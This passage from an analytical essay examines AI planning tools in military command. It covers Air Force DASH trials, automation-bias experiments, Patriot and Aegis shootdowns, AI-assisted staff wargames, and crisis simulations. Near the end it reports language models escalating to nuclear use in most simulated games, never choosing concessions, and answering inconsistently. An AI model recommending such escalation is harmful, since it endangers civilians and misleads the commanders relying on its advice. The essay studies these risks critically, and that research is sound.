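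DASH-3 did not show whether the tools could avoid the cloud problem from DASH-2, because the simulation could not fully include weather and organisers had to announce effects such as closed airfields manually. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but one participant described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Ohlund judged none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use.

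These objections weaken the speed advantage much less than the quality advantage. If people had worked on familiar problems and scored 96%, the best tool's lead in quality would almost disappear, but they would still have taken many minutes longer than the software. Even if a person needed five minutes to correct the software's plan, it would be ready well before the 19 minutes were up.

### Trials in 2026

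In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three of the 2025 tasks, so that one tool's output became the next one's input. A captain quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* said that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for each tasking, and that with the software it completed five or six in the same time.

That is one officer's recollection, and his team had also had a week to practise. But it comes closer to measuring a complete job than the eight seconds from DASH-2 did, and the gain is about five-fold, similar to the seven-fold gain in DASH-1. The very large multiples come from timing the software alone. The gain seems to be much smaller, though still large, once people have to read the options and choose between them. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the data were still being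 analysed and that early trends resembled the previous results.

Another sprint followed in July. *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. Software measured the crews' work with and without the tools, and the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the fighting. These features improved the experiment's design, but the Air Force's account contains no figures for speed or accuracy.

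The US Army took its own planning software, COA-GPT, to a large exercise in California the same month. The Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* says the platform could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. That is a goal, and the DASH results suggest the speedup will apply more to writing the plan than to agreeing on it.

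AI can also give a battalion commander more to read. In a staff training exercise that Small Wars Journal describes, intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages once the staff used AI, but had rarely exceeded three in earlier years. One officer who was not an expert in artillery or intelligence could write guidance on both, which is some evidence that fewer people can do the writing. The comparison with earlier years cannot show whether the orders were any better.

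China has reported a smaller gain. According to CW Pakistan, researchers led by Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology published a paper in March 2026 on a system for battalion commanders. The system uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to combine battlefield reports. It points out the main dangers and what the commander still doesn't know, much as an experienced staff officer would.

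The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, citing the Hong Kong newspaper *South China Morning Post*, reports that an AI system made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders in simulated amphibious assaults and identified relevant information with more than 90% accuracy. If "43% faster" means 43% less time, a ten-minute decision would take 5.7 minutes.

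The 90% accuracy figure is for finding relevant information, so a system could achieve it and still recommend the wrong landing site. According to The Defense Post's headline, the AI outperformed human commanders "with 90% accuracy", but the article gives no accuracy figure for the commanders. 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, which reproduces the opening of the newspaper's story, describes the system as "reportedly deployed", but a simulation is not evidence of deployment.

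The newspaper has also been accused of misreporting Chinese military AI before. In January 2024 it reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and shares in the technology company Baidu fell 11.5%. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) argued that the newspaper had completely misrepresented a very vague journal article, and that the article contained no experiment on Baidu's model. The 2026 report may be more accurate, but its 43% figure deserves less weight than the American figures, which come from the organisation that ran the tests.

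### Beyond the control room

Writing courses of action is one of the 13 decisions in battle management. If all 13 took equally long, software that made this one instantaneous would save just 8% of the time. It probably takes longer than most of the others, so the real saving could be much larger, but testing this step alone cannot show how large. Commanders would also still need time to decide and to send the order on, as in the earlier example of an order passing through three headquarters.

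Some plans need approval from someone outside the control room. Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to launch a space or cyber operation, and instead prepares options for a general. The general may be asleep, busy with another attack or unconvinced. DASH timed the staff work of preparing options, so its results bear only indirectly on the general's decision.

Ohlund's terminology may overstate the general's role. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he says that with a human on the loop, the computer makes, sorts and prioritises all the recommendations, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". By the usual definition this person is still *in* the loop, but if the software has reduced 300 options to three, it has already made most of the choices.

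A fuller test would follow the decision through the whole organisation. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, list eight criteria for effective command. Applied to a brigade crossing a river, they lead to questions like these:

| Criterion | Question at the river |
|---|---|
| Information quality | Does the map show all the enemy's known guns? |
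| Situational awareness | Does the commander know that the ford has flooded? |
| Understanding | Does she realise that the enemy's reserve could reach the bridge first? |
| Shared awareness | Do the brigade and the division have the same crossing time? |
| Decision quality | Was the bridge a better choice than the ford? |
| Decision timeliness | Did the order leave the battalions time to reach the bank? |
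| Synchronization | Will the artillery fire before the boats leave? |
| Calibrated trust and oversight | Does the staff reject the software's bad plans and use its good ones? |

The published DASH results partly cover two of these criteria. They include the time taken to produce options but not to reach a decision, and the share of options that were viable but not whether anyone chose a good one. The evidence on trust is mostly participants' comments. Several battle managers came to trust the tools more, which is good only to the extent that the tools were reliable. The organisers could test for misplaced trust by planting bad plans among the good ones and counting how many the crews rejected.

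A test in one control room can hardly measure shared awareness and synchronisation, which matter most for command layers. Richard and colleagues warn that separately valid outputs may conflict when an organisation combines them. For example, two crews could each receive an excellent plan that relies on the same refuelling aircraft. Both plans would pass a test like DASH-3, but a higher headquarters would have to choose between them. Richard and colleagues also note that the observe-orient-decide-act loop describes a single decision-maker, so it leaves out authorisation and exchanges between levels of command.

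The paper reviews 240 documented testing practices, supported by about a dozen interviews, and includes no experiments. It focuses on agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal with little supervision, often using other software and storing information from earlier work. Such a system changes as its stored information grows, so a score from a two-week trial may no longer reflect its performance after six months in a headquarters.

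A direct test of whether AI can replace a command layer would need four versions of the same simulated division, with and without brigade headquarters, and with and without the software. Testers could time each version from the first report of the enemy until the companies receive their orders, and count the bad or conflicting orders that reach them. To show that AI can replace the headquarters, the division with software but no brigade headquarters would have to match the division with both. Beating the division that has headquarters but no software would show only that the software is useful.

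## Experiments and surveys on how people treat machine advice

The published DASH results do not show how often battle managers would have rejected a bad plan. Other researchers have tested this more directly by giving people some deliberately wrong advice and counting how many follow it. How often people follow bad advice matters more in a shorter chain of command, because fewer people see a recommendation before someone acts on it.

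### Ten aircraft, ten seconds

The largest of these experiments dates from 2022, before chatbots were common. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether aircraft shown in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They began with five practice rounds that had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds for each picture and could see only part of the aircraft clearly.

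After most answers, a supposed teammate offered a second opinion, and participants could then keep or change their answer. The teammate was either an AI or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether its suggestion was right.

Participants changed 23% of their answers. If half the suggestions were right, about half would have contradicted the participant's initial answer, so participants probably changed their answer in nearly half of those cases.

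How readily participants followed the AI's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's quiz score, familiarity and experience with AI into one index. People with the lowest scores changed about 20% of their answers after AI advice. The rate rose to 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. The 16% is the least certain of the three figures because very few people were at the top of the scale, with only 25 participants answering both quiz questions correctly.

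These rates include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure how often the AI misled people. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and a person who is guessing loses little by taking advice. They also deferred to human advisers. When the adviser had supposedly passed extensive testing, people followed a human slightly more often than an AI.

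### Cadets at West Point

Future army officers did better on the same test. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave it to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

| | Young public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
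| Answers changed after any advice | 23% | 14% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Average stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The third row covers only the easier rounds, in which people could find the right answer from the picture themselves. It adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets switched to wrong answers less than half as often as the young public, although the two groups expressed almost equal trust in AI. Within the two groups, stated trust did not predict who would switch to a wrong answer.

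The 8.3% figure understates how often cadets ended up wrong when the AI was wrong, because some had already made the same mistake before seeing its suggestion and so had no reason to change their answer. If the cadets were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, they started with the right answer in 77% of these cases and gave it up in about 8%, so they ended up right in about 69%. On the same assumption, the young public ended up right in about 34%. The cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft accounts for 25 points of that 35-point gap, and their resistance to bad advice for only ten. Officers who can do the task themselves are therefore much more likely to notice when the software has done it badly.

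Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study cannot establish that. West Point selects its students, the cadets were all at an American academy while the public came from nine countries, and the two surveys were three years apart.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the young public hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and a tested system usually does deserve more trust. In this experiment, however, the "tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. The cadets were relying on a claim they could not check, as a commander does when a supplier tells her that its planning software has passed its trials.

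### Video clips and written plans

People seem to defer less when they can see the answer for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian trainee officers to act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

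The labels made no detectable difference, whether right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees ignored the labels because they trusted their own eyes. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but the result is plausible because 20 seconds is long enough to tell a rifle from a camera. A division commander who reads that the enemy's reserve is four hours from the river cannot check it by looking, so in that respect she is closer to the people who saw half an aircraft for seven seconds.

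She also differs from both groups because planning software gives her a page of reasons rather than a label. The best-known experiment with professionals and a language model took place in 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It improved their work on most tasks. But on a problem designed to mislead the model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked alone. Current models would avoid many of GPT-4's mistakes, though probably not all, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot. No armed force seems to have published a similar test in which officers under time pressure judge written courses of action, some deliberately flawed.

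Better software may make people worse at checking it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Suppose software gets 10 of every 100 recommendations wrong and an officer catches six of them, so four get through. A better version gets two in 100 wrong, but she has come to trust it and catches only one error in five. On average, 1.6 bad recommendations per 100 now get through, so the force makes fewer mistakes. But the officer used to stop a bad recommendation about once in every 17 she read, and now does so once in every 250. She keeps her authority but rarely uses it to change anything. An army could reasonably accept that for routine supply decisions, but should find it worrying for strikes near a hospital.

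Laboratory experiments probably overstate how careful people would be in war. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites evidence that people defer to machines more under pressure and stress. A seven-second limit creates some pressure, but the participants were not under fire and made only ten or twelve decisions.

### Rejecting good advice

Commanders can also be too suspicious of software. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the two experiments had 2,015 participants and found strong evidence of "algorithmic aversion", the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even when it is good.

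*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The difference was largest for strikes likely to cause heavy collateral damage and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

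This study is the best evidence against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. Its participants belonged to an armed force that uses such systems, and its sample was far larger than the one at West Point. But the comparison measures which source people prefer, not whether they notice a wrong target. People may have been too wary of the machine or too trusting of the human officers. A reviewer who is more sceptical of AI in general will reject more good recommendations as well as more bad ones.

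The number of decisions may also matter. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that identifies a hundred targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. An officer may be suspicious of the first few targets and much less so by the end of the week.

Kahn and colleagues also report a high rate of aversion in their West Point study, but their figure is misleading. They count a cadet as averse if the AI was right and she did not change her answer, which happened in 229 of 516 rounds, or 44%. The AI would have been right in only about half of the rounds, about 258, so by this measure the cadets rejected good advice nearly nine times out of ten. But they got 77% of the practice rounds right, so most of them had probably already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from a cadet's confidence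 in her first answer.

### What senior officers say they trust

The officers who would command a division are much more senior than cadets, and the main evidence on them comes from surveys. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They were mid-career and senior officers, mostly aged 36 to 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group.

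Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally strong opponent. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to a score from 0 to 1.

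| Feature | Lower trust | Higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared between human and machine: 0.68 |
| Civilian deaths | Highest level: 0.47 | Lowest level: about 0.3 higher |

Officers also trusted the technology more when it collected intelligence than when it carried out strikes. They trusted it more when it contributed more to the mission and when international rules governed it. Their trust depended little on whether it worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China and Russia had it too. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

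Civilian deaths affected the scores almost three times as much as precision did, which suggests that the officers were partly rating whether they approved of the outcome. Lushenko defines trust as the expectation that a technology will perform reliably, but a reliable bomb can still kill a thousand civilians. A low score in such a case is weak evidence of whether the officer would question the software's advice.

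The study is also less about strategic decisions than its title suggests. Lushenko presents the results as evidence on AI in the "war room", where leaders debate whether and how to use force, but the scenario describes equipment that an army uses in battle. He argues that the same attitudes probably apply at every level of war. This is less certain because his earlier research with Robert Sparrow found that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. He suggests that other researchers run the survey with scenarios explicitly about deterrence or ending a war.

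Lushenko acknowledges that a survey does not reproduce the sleeplessness and anxiety of a crisis. A larger problem is that stated trust may not predict behaviour. The West Point cadets and the young public had nearly the same trust scores but behaved very differently. If senior officers say they want a human to share control, armies should take that preference seriously, but it is weak evidence that those officers would catch a bad plan when exhausted.

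### Patriot and Aegis

An organisation's training and procedures can matter as much as its members' individual views of AI. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles automatically and can guide missiles to shoot them down. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare how the two services ran these systems. They describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human, and attribute this to differences in doctrine, training and certification.

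During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Breaking Defense reports that these were two of 11 launches. The crews could have stopped them, because the Patriot had what its manufacturer, Raytheon, described as "automated operations" that a human could override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. But the Army's established practice was to rely on the automated settings, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, and the software misidentified the aircraft.

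John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew officially supervises the system but does not know enough to intervene.

Poor contact with higher headquarters also contributed to the loss of the Tornado. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the accident, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace. Their headquarters could give them little help, which is roughly the situation of a battalion whose brigade has been removed and whose division is busy.

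The Navy relied more on people, but it made the opposite mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement.

The comparison makes it hard to blame automation bias on the technology alone, since similar automation led to opposite errors. But it rests on three shootdowns over 15 years, and nobody has published how often Patriot or Aegis crews were right to overrule the system or accept its advice. A ship at sea also faces different threats from a battery protecting an advancing army. The comparison is more useful for showing that procedures can undo good individual judgement. If the standing orders of a slimmed-down headquarters tell officers to accept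 the software's plan unless they can prove it wrong within two minutes, even careful officers will approve bad plans.

### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers have tried several ways to make people check machine advice properly. Some add only seconds to a decision, but others need the time and people that a shorter chain of command is meant to save.

One remedy is to make people form their own view before they see the machine's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of forcing people to think, in an experiment with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People relied less on bad AI advice with these methods than when they simply received explanations with the advice, but they liked the most effective designs least. Participants in both aircraft experiments also answered before seeing the advice, and this did not prevent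 every error. We cannot tell from those experiments how much it helped, because no participants saw the advice first.

The general in the earlier example has three minutes for each of her 40 daily strike approvals, which is too little time to work out her own answer before she reads the software's. Her staff could prepare an independent estimate for her, if the army has not cut the people who would write it.

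Telling users how uncertain the software is takes almost no time, so it would suit a short chain of command. Describing the software as "still undergoing testing" was a crude way to do this. It made cadets much less likely to change their answers, but in the nine-country sample it made a difference of less than two percentage points for AI advice. A warning about the whole system also does not help users tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. That would require an accurate confidence level for each recommendation, and someone would have to keep checking those levels against what happened.

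Explanations have had mixed results. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detail made people as willing to act on the machine's information as on a human's, which helps if the machine is right. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how biased AI advice affected hospital clinicians' diagnoses. It lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below what they achieved without AI. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, found that the most effective designs prompt people to question and independently verify the output. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

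Much of what a second headquarters provides is independent verification. The experiments at West Point and in Australia tested people individually, so they cannot show how much a second reviewer would add. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest experiments with teams. A second officer who deferred to the same software would add little, so she should make her own decision before seeing the first officer's decision or the software's advice. An army without brigades could arrange this check inside the division headquarters, but every shift would need an additional qualified officer who was free when the decision came up.

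Training also takes time, but mostly before the war. The cadets' results suggest that the most valuable training is in the underlying task. Officers would therefore have to keep planning river crossings without software so that they could recognise when the software has planned one badly. Removing headquarters would leave them fewer posts in which to practise.

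## Wargames that tested AI-assisted staffs

In a wargame, players command opposing forces and an umpire decides what their moves achieve. A game can therefore show how a whole staff uses software against an enemy who reacts, which the Air Force's planning trials and the experiments on individuals could not. How much it shows depends on who plays and who umpires, and in several recent games language models filled both roles.

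### Three designs for a smaller staff

The most detailed proposal for AI-assisted staffs is *Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Western staffs still divide their work into sections such as intelligence, operations and logistics, much as staffs did in Napoleon's time. Jensen and Strohmeyer consider this arrangement too slow now that AI agents can do much of the planning, and propose three replacements, each based on a sociologist's theory.

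The Networked Staff keeps the staff sections but makes them much smaller and gives each one its own agent. If a division is defending a river, the intelligence agent predicts where the enemy will cross and passes the prediction to the artillery agent, which picks target areas and checks the ammunition. People in each section review the agents' work before it reaches the commander. This review can slow the staff down, and the plan suffers if the link between two agents fails.

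In the Relational Staff, competing clusters of agents each write a complete plan within seconds. One cluster might plan to wear the enemy down at the river, and another to shell it before it attacks. A human "switcher", probably the commander, compares the plans and chooses one. This design needs the fewest people, but it depends heavily on the switcher's experience and makes the switcher an obvious target.

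The Adaptive Staff relies on continuous feedback. A small human staff develops a plan with a planning agent, and other agents adjust it for supplies, the condition of the troops and the enemy's likely routes. The staff and commander then guide the next version, so people shape the plan throughout instead of only approving it at the end.

All three designs change the staff inside a headquarters but not the chain of command. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect "fewer staff layers between the battlefield and the commander", but they do not name an echelon to abolish or say how many units each commander would direct. Their study is therefore relevant to reducing staffs, but it cannot show whether an army could do without its brigades.

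### Models as players and judges

Jensen and Strohmeyer tested the designs against three campaigns from Chinese military doctrine, typically aimed at Taiwan. In the first, a blockade, China cuts the island's sea and air links. In the second, missiles and other weapons hit command posts, supply centres and air defences. In the third, Chinese troops land by sea and air.

No person commanded either side in these tests, which the study calls wargames. The researchers loaded more than 200 texts on the theories, staff history and American and Chinese doctrine into Donovan, a military AI platform made by Scale AI. They also gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models worked out how each theory might change a staff, listed the strengths and weaknesses of the resulting design, and described how it would cope with each campaign. The models also did the scoring, with 90 scores for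 each design. Military officers took part only in three workshops of about ten people, who discussed what the models had written.

| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The Adaptive Staff came first overall because the models predicted that constant revision would keep its plans current and help it recover from jamming and destroyed command posts. The Relational Staff scored higher in the landing, so the study's summary is wrong that the Adaptive Staff won every campaign. Jensen and Strohmeyer think the landing may depend more on coordinated human judgement.

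The Adaptive Staff's overall score also looks wrong. The published figure is 4.39, but its three campaign scores average 4.23. The other two designs' overall scores match their campaign averages. If the campaign scores are correct, the Adaptive Staff's lead over the Relational Staff is 0.33 points instead of 0.49.

Jensen and Strohmeyer report statistically significant differences between the designs. This shows that the models' answers were fairly consistent, but ninety answers from three models are much weaker evidence than ninety separate battles. The models also judged descriptions, and a staff described as continuously adapting will sound good at handling disruption. Because nobody scored a conventional staff, the study has no measurements to support its claim that smaller staffs produced more viable options faster than "larger legacy organizations".

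Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame that relies on language models should inform military planning or doctrine without a safety case that others can audit. One of his concerns is that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens in the game. He presents no experiment, but his argument applies well to the CSIS study, where the models graded staffs they had helped design.

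The study's sponsors and one of its authors had an interest in the subject. CSIS states that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded it, and that Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which makes Donovan. He previously ran that Pentagon office's Global Information Dominance Experiments, and the study recommends a follow-on series. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that the existing series pays for Donovan licences. None of this proves bias, and Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results "only illustrative". They mainly recommend several years of experiments, which would be sensible whichever design had performed best.

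### Games at the Army War College

The US Army War College ran games with human players in the same month. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes one on 18 July 2025, set in the Pacific, for officers training to work in the headquarters that runs the Army's forces across a region. One team had Donovan, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first, but the players turned to it as soon as they were allowed to.

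In one game, the AI tool Donovan gave the players a plan that looked sound but did not account for limits on their resources. The players built on it and took 30 minutes to realise it would not work. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the episode delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe this as anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later thinking towards it. A colonel's rough sketch can anchor a staff too. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how a team without the software performed, so the game cannot show whether the machine's plan was harder to abandon than a person's would have been. The team eventually found the flaw, and the reported deference comes from one player.

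In an exercise on 1 July, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor Donovan raised it. The omission is poor evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent, because Taiwan has figured in earlier disputes between America and China, and the students missed it too. The lead facilitator said that students had tended to leave Taiwan out of their proposals since it became a less popular topic in the news.

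Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". It supports one claim about the software's ability and another about people's deference to it. The claim about ability is more dated, because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. Wilcox and Pfaff describe further faults from a week-long game in May 2025, when Donovan estimated figures such as movement times instead of calculating them, could not reason about geography and retained little of earlier exchanges without help. A current model connected to a route planner and a database would probably avoid most of these mistakes.

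The player's deference is a human behavior, so the finding remains relevant as models improve. Research on consistently accurate automation suggests that such deference may even become more common. The War College could learn more by repeating the Pacific game with a current model, a deliberately flawed plan and a comparison team that receives the same plan from a human officer.

Wilcox and Metcalf also reply directly to the CSIS study, arguing that AI agents do not yet justify a significant reorganisation of staffs, partly because of the faults they saw in 2025. The argument from those faults has weakened, but their objection still has force because neither CSIS nor the War College compared a redesigned staff with an ordinary one against the same human opponent.

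### A corps headquarters in software

An exercise described in Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) came closer to replacing a command layer. For two weeks at the Army's Command and General Staff College, 61 students acted as the staff of a division, while a single medical service officer represented the corps above them with the help of a language model. The model supplied intelligence, reports of damage to the enemy and news of neighbouring divisions. When one of those divisions fell 12 hours behind in the scenario, the model identified two questions for intelligence officers about a possible gap between the units.

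This helped the college instructors, but the software did not have to command anything. The neighbouring divisions existed only in the simulation, so no real generals were competing for the same helicopters. By the third day, after the instructors had fed its own summaries back into it, the software was forecasting the enemy's movements five days ahead. This was much easier than forecasting a real enemy's movements, because the software was also writing the reports about the simulated enemy. Thad Weist, the instructor who wrote the article, recommends the method for training but warns that it could encourage automation bias.

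### Language models in nuclear crises

If staffs are going to take advice from language models, it matters whether the models tend to recommend escalation. Researchers have tested this by having models play national leaders or their advisers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models studied escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between America and China, and found the models more aggressive. The models in both studies are now obsolete, but newer ones have also escalated.

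In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one.

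At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out nuclear war. Payne's totals count those two cases as nuclear war by GPT-5.2, so accidents may also have raised the 95% figure somewhat.

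GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale that reaches 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores was 175 in games without a deadline, roughly the level of nuclear posturing, and 900 in games with one, beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack. Claude's median stayed around 850 in both. Payne attached the deadlines to particular scenarios, some of which involved fear of a first strike or threats to a regime's survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

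*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a much larger study by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI, found less escalation. It collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models. On questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although the models threatened to do so in 8% to 22% of answers. The study has no human answers for comparison.

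The two results differ partly because the benchmark counts single answers, while Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 31 choices by the two players together. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it. Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per choice. The setting probably explains much of the remaining difference, since GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Payne's models had to win a long contest against an opponent that was also escalating, whereas each benchmark question stood alone.

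Small changes to a prompt can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the same history of nine escalating rounds and asked each to choose the final move. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. League and Dawson ran their own game between two AI-led nuclear states, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. It could come from a model's training, the scenario or the rules of the game, and each cause would need a different remedy.

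For a staff, inconsistency may be as serious a problem as aggression. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Asking again takes seconds, but a staff that asked only once would not know that the advice might have been different. If a brigade, a division and a corps each consulted the same model, they might get three different answers and mistake random variation for independent judgement.

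### Time to avoid a war

Some people defend slow, layered decision-making because it leaves time to avoid a war. While a request to attack passes between headquarters, new reports can arrive, an officer can object and diplomats can talk. If software tends to recommend escalation, that time matters more. The officers at the Shangri-La Dialogue had a similar worry, that AI would drastically shorten the time for decisions.

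Jensen and Strohmeyer accept part of this argument. They write that the Relational Staff would be the best safeguard in the early, ambiguous days of a blockade, when human judgement could stop a local incident from becoming a wider war. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders. They still prefer the Adaptive Staff overall because they expect it to move faster once the situation is clear.

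The Cuban missile crisis supports the case for delay more than the case for command layers. Payne notes that recordings of President Kennedy's advisory committee run to 43 hours. But the committee was a small group around the president, and it had time to argue because he chose not to attack at once. The submarine commanders were far from their headquarters, so their restraint depended more on the judgement of the officers on board than on review by several superiors.

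Payne's deadline games gave the models no less time to think on each turn, so they do not show that haste causes escalation. The models faced a known deadline, soon to arrive, at which whoever was behind would lose. A leader who believes she is about to lose her last chance may escalate however long her staff has deliberated, and a slow chain of command does not change that belief.

When the enemy sets the deadline, extra command layers can even shorten the time for deliberation. Suppose a president has six hours to answer an ultimatum, and her military options come up through three headquarters at the same speed as the order in the earlier example went down. They take 270 minutes to reach her, which leaves 90 to decide. The planning software cuts the 270 minutes to 108, which leaves her 252. Removing one headquarters as well would give her another 36 minutes. She can use the extra time for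 diplomacy or for questioning the options.

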